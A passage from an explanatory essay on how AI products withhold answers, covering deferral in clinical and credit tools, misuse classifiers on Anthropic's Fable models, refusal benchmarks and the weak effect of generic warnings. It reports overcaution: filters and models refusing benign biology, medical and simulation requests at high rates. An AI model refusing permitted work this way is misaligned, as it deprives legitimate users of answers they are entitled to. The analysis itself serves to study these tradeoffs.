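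They suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that a deferral didn't mean this. Or they may have thought more readily of the causes with visible scores and less about the others. Either should make clinicians treat the deferred condition less often whether or not the patient had it, but unneeded treatments stayed at the no-AI level. If sensitivity here means how well clinicians told patients who needed a treatment from those who didn't, it was about 0.75 without AI and 0.43 with predictions withheld, based on the averages in the table. On those figures, clinicians' judgment got worse rather than merely more cautious. But the intervals for unneeded treatments are wide enough to allow for a real fall, so the hint explanation remains possible.

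Clinicians also found the cases slightly harder when the tool withheld some predictions. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated difficulty at 1.17 on average without AI, 1.20 with every prediction shown and 1.27 with some withheld.

Withholding predictions seemed to do less harm among clinicians with prior experience of AI. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% with predictions withheld. Among the 78 who had, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, and accuracy returned to its no-AI level of 61%. Clinicians may learn what a withheld prediction means by using a tool, in which case a hospital would see the most harm just after introducing one. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to test differences between subgroups.

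A real tool would probably do worse than this one, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld the wrong predictions and some correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. A hospital would have to rely on a confidence score and would still show some wrong predictions. The design does isolate how people react to the message, and random assignment makes the comparison between the two versions of the tool fair. The comparison with no AI is weaker, because everyone did the unaided cases first and may have been more tired by the later ones.

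### How the message affects the decision

In an earlier experiment, telling people that an AI had deferred made them more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI's score fell in an uncertain range for all 80 photographs, and the researchers chose them so that its predictions were right for exactly half. Each participant judged 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with its prediction, and 20 with both.

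Telling people that the AI had deferred made them more accurate, but telling them what it would have predicted made them less accurate. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the deferral note alone. The averages that Bondi and colleagues report imply about 56% with the prediction alone and 59% with both.

The predictions hurt people's accuracy because people and the AI tended to struggle with the same photographs. When the AI was right, most people already agreed with it, so seeing its prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When the AI was wrong, people were close to guessing on their own, and seeing its prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%. People also followed the prediction more when they were unsure of their own answer.

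Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the deferral note as a sign that a photograph was difficult and so concentrated harder. They didn't record response times, which might have helped to settle the question. The clinicians also rated cases as harder when the tool deferred, but their decisions got worse.

People shown a photograph with a deferral note had only a yes-or-no question to answer, whereas clinicians still saw scores for other causes in most deferred cases, which could draw attention away from the missing score. The comparisons also differ. Photographs without a message were mixed in with others that had one, so judgments of them don't show how people would judge with no AI at all. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise.

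The office manager's draft is closer to the clinicians' screen, because it is complete except for the date. If the date is left blank without explanation, the manager might think the contract doesn't set one. A note that two messages give different dates would rule out that reading and show the manager where to look. However, neither experiment tested a message that explained a deferral.

### Advice that comes after a gap

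Withholding some answers can also change how people treat the answers they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants made a choice, saw a message from the AI, and could then change their choice.

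One group received advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial. In fact, they showed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random. On the last two decisions, the AI advised participants in both groups, each time recommending a good option they had not chosen. The researchers counted how often participants switched to it.

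The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 participants who rated themselves highest, abstention raised later acceptance of advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the other 340, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%. That fall is not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects is. Participants' accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, so confidence seems to matter more than skill.

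Abstention seems to have maintained confident participants' willingness to accept advice rather than increased it. On questions they first got wrong, confident participants who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Those who experienced abstention accepted it 60.6% of the time early on and 67.2% later. These comparisons rest on only 182 responses, and the decline in the first group falls just short of statistical significance.

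Wolczynski and colleagues explain this by cognitive burden, the effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own view. In their account, abstention spares confident people the effort of defending their view against the AI's, but less confident people find the decision itself hard, and withholding advice doesn't make it easier. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. On a five-point scale, abstention lowered the burden that confident people reported from 2.64 to 2.14, while the burden that less confident people reported stayed at 2.81.

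However, the researchers estimated that lower burden accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15.1 percentage points by which acceptance rose among confident people. They also asked about burden only after the last decision, so people who had followed the advice may have remembered the session as easier. Another possible explanation is that constant disagreement annoyed confident participants in the group that always received advice, since that group got two extra recommendations to switch in place of the two gaps. But among those participants, the number of disagreements did not predict later acceptance.

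A rise in acceptance is good only if the advice is good. In this experiment it always was, so the study can't show whether abstention also makes confident people more willing to follow wrong advice. In a real product, the answers that pass the threshold should be more accurate than the AI's answers overall, which would justify some extra acceptance. But some would still be wrong, and a person who assumes that the AI withholds every unreliable answer might check those less carefully.

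### Groups with thin data

A single threshold can also withhold far more answers about some groups of people than others, because models tend to be less certain about groups that are scarce in their training data. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine this for consumer credit and for predictions of reoffending. They measure uncertainty as entropy. If p is the probability that the model gives to one of two outcomes, the entropy in bits is:

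H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when the model's estimated probability of an outcome is 0% or 100%, and 1 bit when it is 50%. With a threshold of 0.8 bits, for example, a lender's system would withhold its prediction whenever the estimated probability of default was between about 24% and 76%.

The model is more likely to withhold a prediction for applicants with short or patchy credit histories, which are more common in some groups because of past discrimination in lending. A loan officer reviews their applications without a prediction, so these applicants wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. Two people who are equally likely to repay can therefore go through different processes because the model's training data included fewer people like one of them. Earlier research that Sargeant and colleagues cite found that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between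 groups and even lower accuracy for the group that was already worst served.

The uncertainty may also come from a fault in the model. A model is well calibrated if outcomes it rates as 70% likely happen 70% of the time. A model can be well calibrated across the whole population but not within a small group. If it is underconfident about that group, the lender sends too many of the group's members to manual review. If it is overconfident, the interface shows wrong predictions about them instead of withholding them.

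If people react to a withheld prediction as the clinicians did, withholding will also do more harm to groups whose predictions are withheld more often. Suppose a hospital's tool withholds its prediction for 10% of the patients in one group and 30% in another, and each group has 1,000 patients who need a treatment. If withholding a prediction raises the rate of missed treatments by 11 percentage points compared with having no AI, it adds 11 missed treatments in the first group and 33 in the second.

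Sargeant and colleagues argue that using the same threshold for everyone can still lead to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They think a lender would face less legal risk if it showed every prediction and put a yellow flag on the uncertain ones, because every applicant's case would then get the same information. They are unsure whether this would improve decisions. The wildlife experiment gives some reason for doubt, because people were less accurate when they saw an uncertain prediction with a deferral note than when they saw the note alone. A lender that shows every prediction may treat applicants more equally but make worse decisions about applicants from the groups with the least data.

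## What do legitimate users lose when a safety filter blocks them?

A misuse filter withholds an answer because it may be correct, since working instructions for an attack do more damage than faulty ones. This differs from a lender's system, which withholds a prediction because it may be wrong. The misuse filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI model that checks the request, or the main model's reply as it is being written, and scores it for signs of misuse. If the score passes a threshold, the product can refuse, give part of the answer, or hand the request to a weaker model.

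Chow's rule still applies, but the possible loss is now enormous. If an answer could help someone build a weapon, even a tiny chance of misuse outweighs one user's lost answer, so the company sets a low threshold for blocking and blocks many harmless people. Users lose less if their request is handed to a weaker model, because they still get a reply.

### The filters on Claude Fable

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced two versions of one model in June 2026. Mythos went to selected partners, while the public got Fable, which had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier was triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the product told the user.

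Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifier deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. In signal detection terms, this is a low criterion. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and it covered almost everything in biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" got a reply from the weaker model.

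Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. The figures below come from Anthropic's launch post, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) and *Made with Fable 5.1*, and Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| 2026 | Reported figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| June | Filters fire in under 5% of sessions on average | No comparison |
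| August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch |
| September | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | Earlier Fable 5 filters |
| November | About 55% fewer blocks (cybersecurity 60%, biology 40%) | Fable 5.1 |

None of these figures gives the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks. The June figure includes both justified and unjustified blocks, and the later ones show only how much blocking fell each time. If the two cybersecurity cuts are comparable, about 16% of the original blocks remain (0.4 × 0.4).

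Blocks can also fall for different reasons. Part of September's fall came from a policy change, when Anthropic began letting Fable look for software vulnerabilities. In biology, Anthropic credits a classifier that draws finer distinctions, which would be a gain in sensitivity. To show that gain, Anthropic would have to publish the share of harmful requests the filter caught before and after the change. It says only that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research (work that could be used for good or harm).

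A false alarm can disrupt more than one answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a conversation switched to a weaker model stays there until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the filter again. The filters also scan files, search results and connected apps, so an office manager whose supplier sells laboratory chemicals could be switched to the weaker model because of a contract someone else wrote. Someone could also trigger false alarms deliberately to disrupt a service.

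Some blocked users lose money. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter stops before the model writes anything. It says that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates, but it doesn't give the rates.

Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). That is one executive's account, and Anthropic has published no figures on how many people left.

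Anthropic at first hid another filter, which covered work on building advanced language models. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company said that a visible filter takes time to make robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic soon called this the wrong tradeoff and made the filter visible. It also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as it refined its classifiers. But users who can see that they were blocked can at least try another tool. If the filter is hidden, they can't tell whether a poor answer was caused by the filter or by the limits of the model's ability.

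### What the weaker model's answer is worth

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects independent test results for Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing firm Vals AI measured 55.56% accuracy when it counted the questions that Fable's filters stopped as failures. Accuracy was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered those questions instead, so using this weaker model recovered most of the accuracy lost to the filters.

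Diverting blocked work to a weaker model recovered less on harder tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, but the pass rate was 17.6% where the filter had diverted work to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so a better comparison is between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different filters. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The filters therefore seem to have lowered the score by about five points, even with weaker models handling the diverted work.

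Developers who reach Fable through its programming interface get no fallback unless they set one up. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (July 2026) shows the effect in a test of rare-disease diagnosis, where Fable 5 refused almost every case and named the right disease first in 0.36% of them. Three other models, including Opus 4.8, refused none and scored between 20.9% and 27.7%. A hospital that built a diagnostic tool for rare diseases on this interface without a fallback would have had a stronger model that was useless for the task. On a separate set of medical questions, the filter stopped 39 of 305 refused answers after the model had produced substantial clinical reasoning.

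### How researchers measure false refusals

Researchers usually measure wrongful refusals by sending a model harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and counting how many it refuses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the classic tests are close to saturated, so they no longer distinguish well between current models. Newer tests in specialist fields still produce very high refusal rates.

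*RefusalBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 12 benign biology research prompts, five times each, and the model refused in 91.7% of trials. Across the full set of prompts, which also included riskier ones, models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused less than 1% of the time. Framing the same prompts differently raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6% to 86.7%.

For *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers asked models to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half benign:

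| Model | Toxin stand-ins refused | Benign stand-ins refused | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 44.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 47.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0% |

Opus and Sonnet refused almost equally often, but Opus's sensitivity works out to about 1.5 and Sonnet's to about 0.5. Even Opus's refusals of toxin stand-ins were unhelpful, because the task was itself a safety check.

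The filters can also block work outside the usual safety tests. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate environments in text. Claude Fable 5 refused 80.2% of its items and Fable 5.1 refused 40.9%, nearly always because a filter had flagged the request as a cybersecurity risk. These two belong to a group of four Claude models, and the 16 models outside that group had no such blocks. Cybersecurity flags fell 49% between the two Fable versions, from 1,297 to 661. This supports Anthropic's report of a large cut, although it is smaller than the 60% Anthropic reports for coding sessions.

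Two tests can report different refusal rates because they count refusals differently. Some look for a refusal phrase at the start of a reply. By that method, GPT-5 mini refused 32.8% of prompts in the *Door-in-the-Face* study, but AI judges that read the whole reply counted 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave the lower rate, 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%. The same paper separates refusals made by a filter on the request, by the model itself, and by a filter on the finished reply. A developer who sees only a combined rate can't tell which of these to fix.

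### A small rate across many requests

Filters can be far less intrusive when they cover a narrow danger. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that the company trained on written rules about allowed and forbidden content. On 5,000 randomly selected Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

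The successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds only 3.5% overhead. It uses a probe that takes little compute to check the main model's internal activity and send about 5.5% of traffic to a second, more thorough classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe had flagged. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a similar two-stage check on Claude Opus 5. The 0.05% rate is weak evidence about Fable, because Fable's filters cover much broader subjects.

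Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A filter that blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and 0.05% of the harmless ones will make 950 correct blocks and about 50,000 false alarms:

100,000,000 × 0.0005 = 50,000

About 98% of the filter's blocks therefore fall on harmless requests. If each false alarm wastes five minutes, users lose about 4,170 hours a day, or 4.4 hours for each dangerous request the filter stops. That loss is small if the filter prevents even a few catastrophes, but blocking a dangerous request achieves nothing when the person making it can get equally useful help elsewhere.

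The average also doesn't show how unevenly false alarms are spread across users. If biologists and security engineers send 1% of the requests but get all the false alarms, the filter blocks 5% of their requests. Someone in that group who sends 40 requests a day will run into the filter about twice a day, while most other users never see it.

### Which refusals people mind least

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues in which people found short denials more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than replies that gave information or pointed them elsewhere.

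Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested five kinds of reply on 480 participants: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, a vague partial answer, and a full answer. Each participant judged eight exchanges while imagining a harmless or malicious reason for the request. Partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Participants still preferred full answers, even when the reason they imagined was malicious.

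The partial answers in this experiment also included no notice that anything had been left out. That may be part of why people liked them, but it has the same drawback as Anthropic's hidden filter. A nurse who gets general remarks about a drug may not realize that the product has withheld the dose, and so may not look for it elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether people would like a partial answer as much if it included a notice of what was missing.

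In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 replies from an AI that refused never, occasionally or often. The refusals were due to uncertainty, not suspected misuse. Giving a reason for refusing made people more satisfied when refusals were occasional, but not when they were frequent. If the same is true of misuse filters, better explanations will help least the specialists who are blocked most often. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones.

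None of these three experiments tested a switch to a weaker model. People might prefer it to a refusal, as Anthropic assumes, but the ratings don't show how they would feel about a switch partway through a long task.

### Vetted access

Some companies relax their filters for people who can prove a legitimate need. A security engineer and a criminal may send the same request, so vetting adds information that the text lacks. If dangerous requests are rarer among vetted users, fewer blocks are justified for them.

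Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes separate verification programs through which organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The life-sciences program relaxes only the filters relevant to that work. Pogorelec reports that business customers outside the cybersecurity program can still use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. This arrangement limits what customers can do with the model instead of checking who each of them is.

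OpenAI requires applicants to its life-sciences program to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. It may also ask for other documents. This burden can be heavier for an independent researcher, who may have no institution to name, than for a large laboratory, which can assign someone to the paperwork.

Applicants may also have to wait. By August 2026 Anthropic had enrolled its first life-sciences participants, while other biology and chemistry researchers had to keep using its Opus models. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organizations could use it, so a biologist elsewhere with a legitimate project could still have no way past the filter.

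## Do warnings change how people use AI answers?

Unlike a filter, which decides for the user, a warning helps only if the user then does something different. The user has to notice the warning, understand it, judge that it applies to the answer on the screen, and act on it, usually by checking the answer. Users can drop out at each step, so if 70% get past each one, only about 24% complete all four (0.7 to the fourth power).

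Suppose the office manager's draft gives the delivery date as March 14, above the fixed line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The manager may have stopped noticing that line months ago. Even if they read it and understand it, the same line appears under right and wrong dates, so it gives them no reason to doubt this one. They would also have to open a forty-page contract to check. With a mark beside the date and a note that two messages give different dates, the manager would know that the warning applies to this date and where to look.

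A general warning amounts to a flag on every answer, so h and f in the flagging formula are both 1 and the break-even error rate is c/L. With a two-minute check and a 60-minute loss, checking every answer saves time only if more than one in 30 is wrong. At an error rate of 5%, each check saves the user a net average of one minute, compared with almost 16 minutes for a check prompted by the targeted flags in the earlier example. Even a general warning that everyone obeyed would therefore do little good unless errors were common or caused large losses.

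### What browser warnings showed

Web browsers warned people about dangerous sites long before chatbots existed, and their makers could record what millions of users did next. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analyzed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
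|---|---|---|
| Site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Site's security certificate has a problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users obeyed five of these six warnings, although security specialists had come to assume that users ignore warnings. The warnings filled the whole page and interrupted what the user was doing. The first two kinds were also almost always right, unlike the certificate warnings that Herley criticized.

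Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, a gap that false alarms don't explain. Part of it comes from how the browsers worked. When some important sites had certificate errors, Chrome blocked them with no option to continue, so its users had fewer chances to heed a warning that mattered. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. Firefox also saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. A user who heeded the warning at one site and visited another nine times despite the warning would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The Firefox certificate figure comes from people testing pre-release versions, who may not be typical.

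Explanations helped only when they were in the warning itself. Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" link on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details". Chrome showed the type of error in the main text, and the share of warnings that users overrode ranged from 57.4% for expired certificates to 81.8% for certificates from an untrusted issuer. Firefox didn't show the type of error until users had started to override the warning, and by then it made little difference. If an AI product puts the reason a date may be wrong behind a "Learn more" link, few people are likely to read it.

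Requiring more clicks did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome required two clicks to bypass its malware and phishing warnings and Firefox required one, yet Chrome users bypassed them more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and then click as many times as necessary.

The fixed warning line in a chatbot doesn't interrupt users, and browser warnings that didn't interrupt users worked badly. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study in which Egelman and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people. The attack succeeded 90% of the time among people who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of the time among those who saw its interrupting warning, and never among those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning.

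A person can also obey a warning without understanding it. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reports on a redesign that used graphics to steer people toward the safe choice. Many more people made that choice, although few understood the threat. This works in a browser because the safe choice is a single click that closes the page. With an AI answer, the safe choice is usually to check it, which can mean reading a whole contract, however the warning is designed.

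### How repetition wears a warning out

Akhawe and Felt found signs of habituation. Chrome users dismissed the most common certificate error faster and more often than any other. About half of its click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. People may have had other reasons to hurry past that error, so the timing alone doesn't prove that repetition was the cause.

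Brain imaging gives more direct evidence. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and further after that.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people over five working days, recording their brain activity and eye movements together. Each day they saw 20 warnings four times each in the same form, and another 20 in four different forms, such as with a red background or a jiggling animation. They had to rate how serious each warning was, which kept them looking at the content. Even so, their eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and only 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and it declined less for the warnings whose appearance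 varied.

Showing people 160 warnings a day in a scanner is unlike ordinary use, and it tests whether they look at warnings rather than whether they obey them. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their phones and saw about five permission warnings a day. By the end, participants who saw standard warnings heeded them much less often, while those whose warnings kept changing still heeded them at a high rate.

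A chatbot's fixed notice is far more repetitive than any of these. For a manager who asks 30 questions a day, it will appear about 600 times in a month of work, always in the same place and wording, and usually when nothing is wrong with the answer. Changing its color might regain some attention, but the notice still wouldn't indicate which answer to doubt, so the manager would soon have good reason to ignore the new version too. AI agents' requests for permission have the same problem, and more is at stake when people ignore them.

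### Testing "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested this notice in a randomized trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases that could plausibly be either of two conditions and chose a diagnosis for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. One group saw the notice displayed prominently with the feedback, and the other didn't.

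Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 would mean no effect. If the rate without the notice is 15.3%, that interval puts the true rate with the notice between about 8% and 32%. The trial gives no sign that the notice works, but "Fail" in the title is too strong, because the trial can't rule out that the notice halves or doubles the influence of the AI's advice.

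The students also already relied so little on ChatGPT that any drop caused by a warning would have been hard to detect. Kıyak and colleagues measured how far the advice moved the students' judgments, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average was 0.15, about half the 0.30 found in earlier research on advice. People who trust a chatbot more might respond differently to warnings.

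Kıyak and colleagues deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so the trial also can't show whether the notice helps people tell good advice from bad. The notice may have affected students' thinking rather than their choices. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it (p = 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance).

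Other research is slightly more favorable to general warnings. In the review by Blanchard and colleagues, they have the weakest and most mixed results of the cues that companies could easily use, although Bo and colleagues found that a permanent disclaimer could reduce over-reliance in some settings. Spearing and colleagues warned people that AI was an unreliable source before showing them AI-generated misinformation. The warning lowered people's trust in AI, but the false claims influenced their reasoning just as much. They accepted that AI makes mistakes but didn't apply this to the claims they were reading.

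### Warnings that point at something

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that cues work better when they direct attention to riskier content or make it easier to check. The table applies the cues in their review to the office manager's draft:

| Cue | What the manager might see | Effect on users in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "The AI may be wrong" under every draft | Weak and mixed |
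| Description of typical failures | "Often confuses dates when a thread covers two shipments" | Caught more errors and relied on the AI more appropriately |
| Source | A link to the contract clause | Relied less on wrong answers |
| Stated uncertainty | "I'm not sure, but I think it's March 14" | Relied less on the AI and answered more accurately |
| Explanation | "The supplier confirmed this date in February" | Relied more on right and wrong answers alike |

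In the study in the second row, Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail and saw improvements in three kinds of task. A developer can write this kind of description once and show it to everyone, without needing a confidence score for each answer. But the developer has to know where the system fails, and update the description when a new model fails elsewhere.

The results on sources and explanations come from a large preregistered experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025). Both seem to make an answer more transparent, but they had different effects. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to judge. The explanation in the table would reassure the manager just as much if the supplier had never confirmed the date. People relied less on a wrong explanation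 when it contradicted itself, so a visible flaw can act as an unintended warning.

An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) compared two ways for an AI search engine to express uncertainty about medical questions. First-person wording, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects. Both are useful only if the model hedges when its answer is likely to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* found that models' spontaneous hedges separate right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues instead matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, which made people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

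Chatbots rarely give people links, which are the easiest evidence to check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Among answers that made a checkable claim and got a relevant reply, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because about a third of the appeals to authority in a small audit were misclassified and the saved conversations had lost some links that users would have seen. Still, a manager who reads "according to the contract" may wrongly assume that someone has checked the date.

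Biswas and Lin also looked at what users wrote next. The odds that a user asked for evidence or confirmation, rather than carrying on, were about 10% higher after an answer that expressed uncertainty and about 23% higher after one that suggested checking. These differences are small, and the wording may not have caused them, since a model may hedge on questions that users would have doubted anyway. The records also miss people who checked elsewhere without saying so.

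The largest field evidence on specific cautions comes from a trial at a hospital in China, covering more than 10,000 visits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, gave a random half of one group of patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached a caution, for instance about side effects, to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. It recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of its mentions of them.

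Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, so the estimated effect on actual users was a 27-point drop in prescriptions. That is far more than any fixed notice has achieved, and both changes were in the direction the cautions advised. Chen and colleagues randomized access to the chatbot, not the cautions, so other parts of the conversation may have contributed. They also can't tell whether the prescriptions patients didn't get were unnecessary.

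### How often chatbots still say they are not doctors

A model can write a disclaimer into its answer, in addition to the fixed notice on the screen. Estimates of how often models do this vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports how often models released from 2022 to 2025 included a disclaimer when answering 500 medical questions. The study counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise, and ignored suggestions to see a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for those of 2024 and 0.97% for those of 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about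 mental health and 0.3% of those about medication safety.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their rates for individual models, which average about 10% because Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers often. Disclaimers were also rarer in models that read the images more accurately. Sharma and colleagues consider this dangerous because people may mistake a fluent answer for a doctor's opinion. By the break-even arithmetic, a warning becomes less useful as errors become rarer, but an uncaught medical error can do far more harm than the loss of an hour.

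Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted disclaimers and referrals together and found almost the opposite. Of 908 answers that four models gave to real patients' questions in July 2025, 97% indicated that the person should consult a medical professional. All four models gave stronger advice in more urgent cases.

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, counted the two separately. They collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models, describing the same cases as a clinician, a relative or the patient would. Overall, 85% of answers recommended a professional, while 11% said that the model was not a doctor or not qualified. Here are six of the more recent models:

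| Model | Recommends a professional, to clinicians | Recommends a professional, to patients | Says it is not a doctor, to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 54% | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 77% | 100% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 99% | 28% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 57% | 76% | 1% |

Disclaimers in the strict sense have become rare in many models, but not all. Twenty-one of the 41 models included one in under 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. Sharma and colleagues found none from Grok 3. Grok 4.6 gave one to 40% of patients, but the two studies asked different questions. The referral figures are less certain because an AI judge counted them. On a sample where it found a referral in 85% of answers, human coders found one in 74%.

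Referrals are more useful than disclaimers because they give people a next step. Like targeted warnings, they vary with the urgency of the case and with who is asking. But a model that refers 99% of patients to a professional does so whether its answer is right or wrong, so the referral doesn't help people decide which answers to trust. All three studies also tested the models through developers' interfaces. People using a chatbot's app may see a fixed notice on the screen even when the answer contains no disclaimer.

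### Why companies keep the general notice

A general notice costs a company almost nothing. It needs no confidence score, adds no delay and can't single out a correct answer by mistake. A targeted warning needs a detector that works, and any wrong answer the detector misses appears without a warning while other answers carry one. Users may then assume that someone has checked the unmarked answer.

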